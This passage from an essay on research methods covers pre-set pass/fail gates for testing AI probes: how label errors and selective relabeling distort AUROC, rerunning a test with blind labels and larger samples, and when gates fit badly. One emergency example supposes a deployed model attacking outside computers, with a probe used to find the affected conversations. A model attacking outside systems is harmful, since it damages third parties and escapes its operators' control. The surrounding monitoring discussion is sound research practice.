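There is a better version of the argument. When the probe compares a mislabeled prompt with a real test prompt, both are tests, so it ranks them "correctly" only half the time. If a share e of the ordinary prompts are really typical test prompts, then on average

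measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With 20 wrong labels out of 200, e is 0.10, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score only 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86. The threshold would then have been too strict for these data. But the team has to check the labels to know e, and it can then correct any that are wrong. By the same formula, about 15 of the 200 labels would have to be wrong for a true score of 0.90 to fall to 0.87, so if the team finds just four errors, the labels are not the main reason for the miss.

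Relabeling is more reasonable than lowering the threshold. But so far the team has looked only at prompts that the probe ranked badly, and correcting or removing those will nearly always raise the AUROC. If the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, dropping the 10 worst-ranked prompts from each group would raise an AUROC of 0.87 to about 0.93, even if every label had been right.

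Someone who hasn't seen the scores should therefore check all 400 labels against a written rule. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* describes a researcher who took a similar precaution by choosing a statistical model using data whose key variable had been shuffled. This let the researcher pick a suitable model without being able to steer the analysis toward a preferred result.

Suppose the blind check finds 20 wrong labels, and correcting them raises the probe's score from 0.87, which missed the threshold, to 0.91. The team still shouldn't record a pass, because it checked the labels only after a disappointing score. It should report the missed threshold, the label errors and both scores. The test was faulty, so the result is neither a go nor a stop. The team should also check the labels behind its earlier passes, since wrong labels could have helped the probe there.

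The remaining option is to rerun the test. Scoring the same prompts again would give the same number, so the team needs new prompts. It should check their labels before computing any scores, keep the threshold at 0.90, and have an outsider approve the plan.

The team should also use more prompts. With 400, a probe whose true AUROC is 0.91 would pass only about three times in four, and one at 0.87 would pass about one time in 20. With 1,600, the probe at 0.91 would pass about nine times in ten and the one at 0.87 less than once in 1,000. Enlarging the sample before the rerun raises little suspicion because it makes the team less likely to fail a good probe or pass a bad one. If the new score is 0.88, the team should follow its failure branch rather than look for more bad labels.

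### Where gates fit badly

Purely exploratory work has little need for gates. Bayesian Spectacles strongly supports preregistration but agrees that such work doesn't urgently need it. Researchers can try whatever they like, as long as they accept that their p-values no longer have their usual meaning and test the resulting idea on new data. Søgaard and colleagues mention a study that found a language model transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structures. Its researchers could hardly have listed in advance every pattern that might be interesting. A team doing such work needs at most a time limit and a rule that its findings don't yet count as confirmed.

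Very quick experiments don't need their own gates either. If a probe takes five minutes to train, spending an hour writing its gate wastes more time than a false go would. Søgaard and colleagues propose limiting preregistration to research where being wrong would do serious harm, partly because researchers in their field can quickly correct most mistakes. But quick experiments also make it easy to try hundreds of combinations and keep the best. A sensible compromise is to run these experiments freely and put one gate after them, before anyone spends months building on the best result.

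Emergencies are different because waiting does harm. Suppose a company discovers that its deployed model is attacking outside computers, and a probe that hasn't passed its gate might help investigators find the affected conversations. It would make little sense to collect 1,600 labeled prompts first. The rule based on the harm from each kind of error already allows for this, because delay makes a false stop more harmful. If the two errors become equally harmful, the company needs to be only 50% sure that the probe works. The threshold changes because of the harm from delay, regardless of the probe's score.

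Medical researchers faced a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ideas about which outcomes to measure changed while trials were running. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* describes how to change a trial's primary outcome partway through without raising the false positive rate. The method assumes that the trial's own data played no part in the decision to change.

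A company could also call a competitor's product launch an emergency. It should therefore decide beforehand who can declare an emergency, and allow only actions it can reverse, such as flagging conversations for people to read. The exception should expire after a few weeks, when the company has to stop using the probe unless it passes its normal gate.
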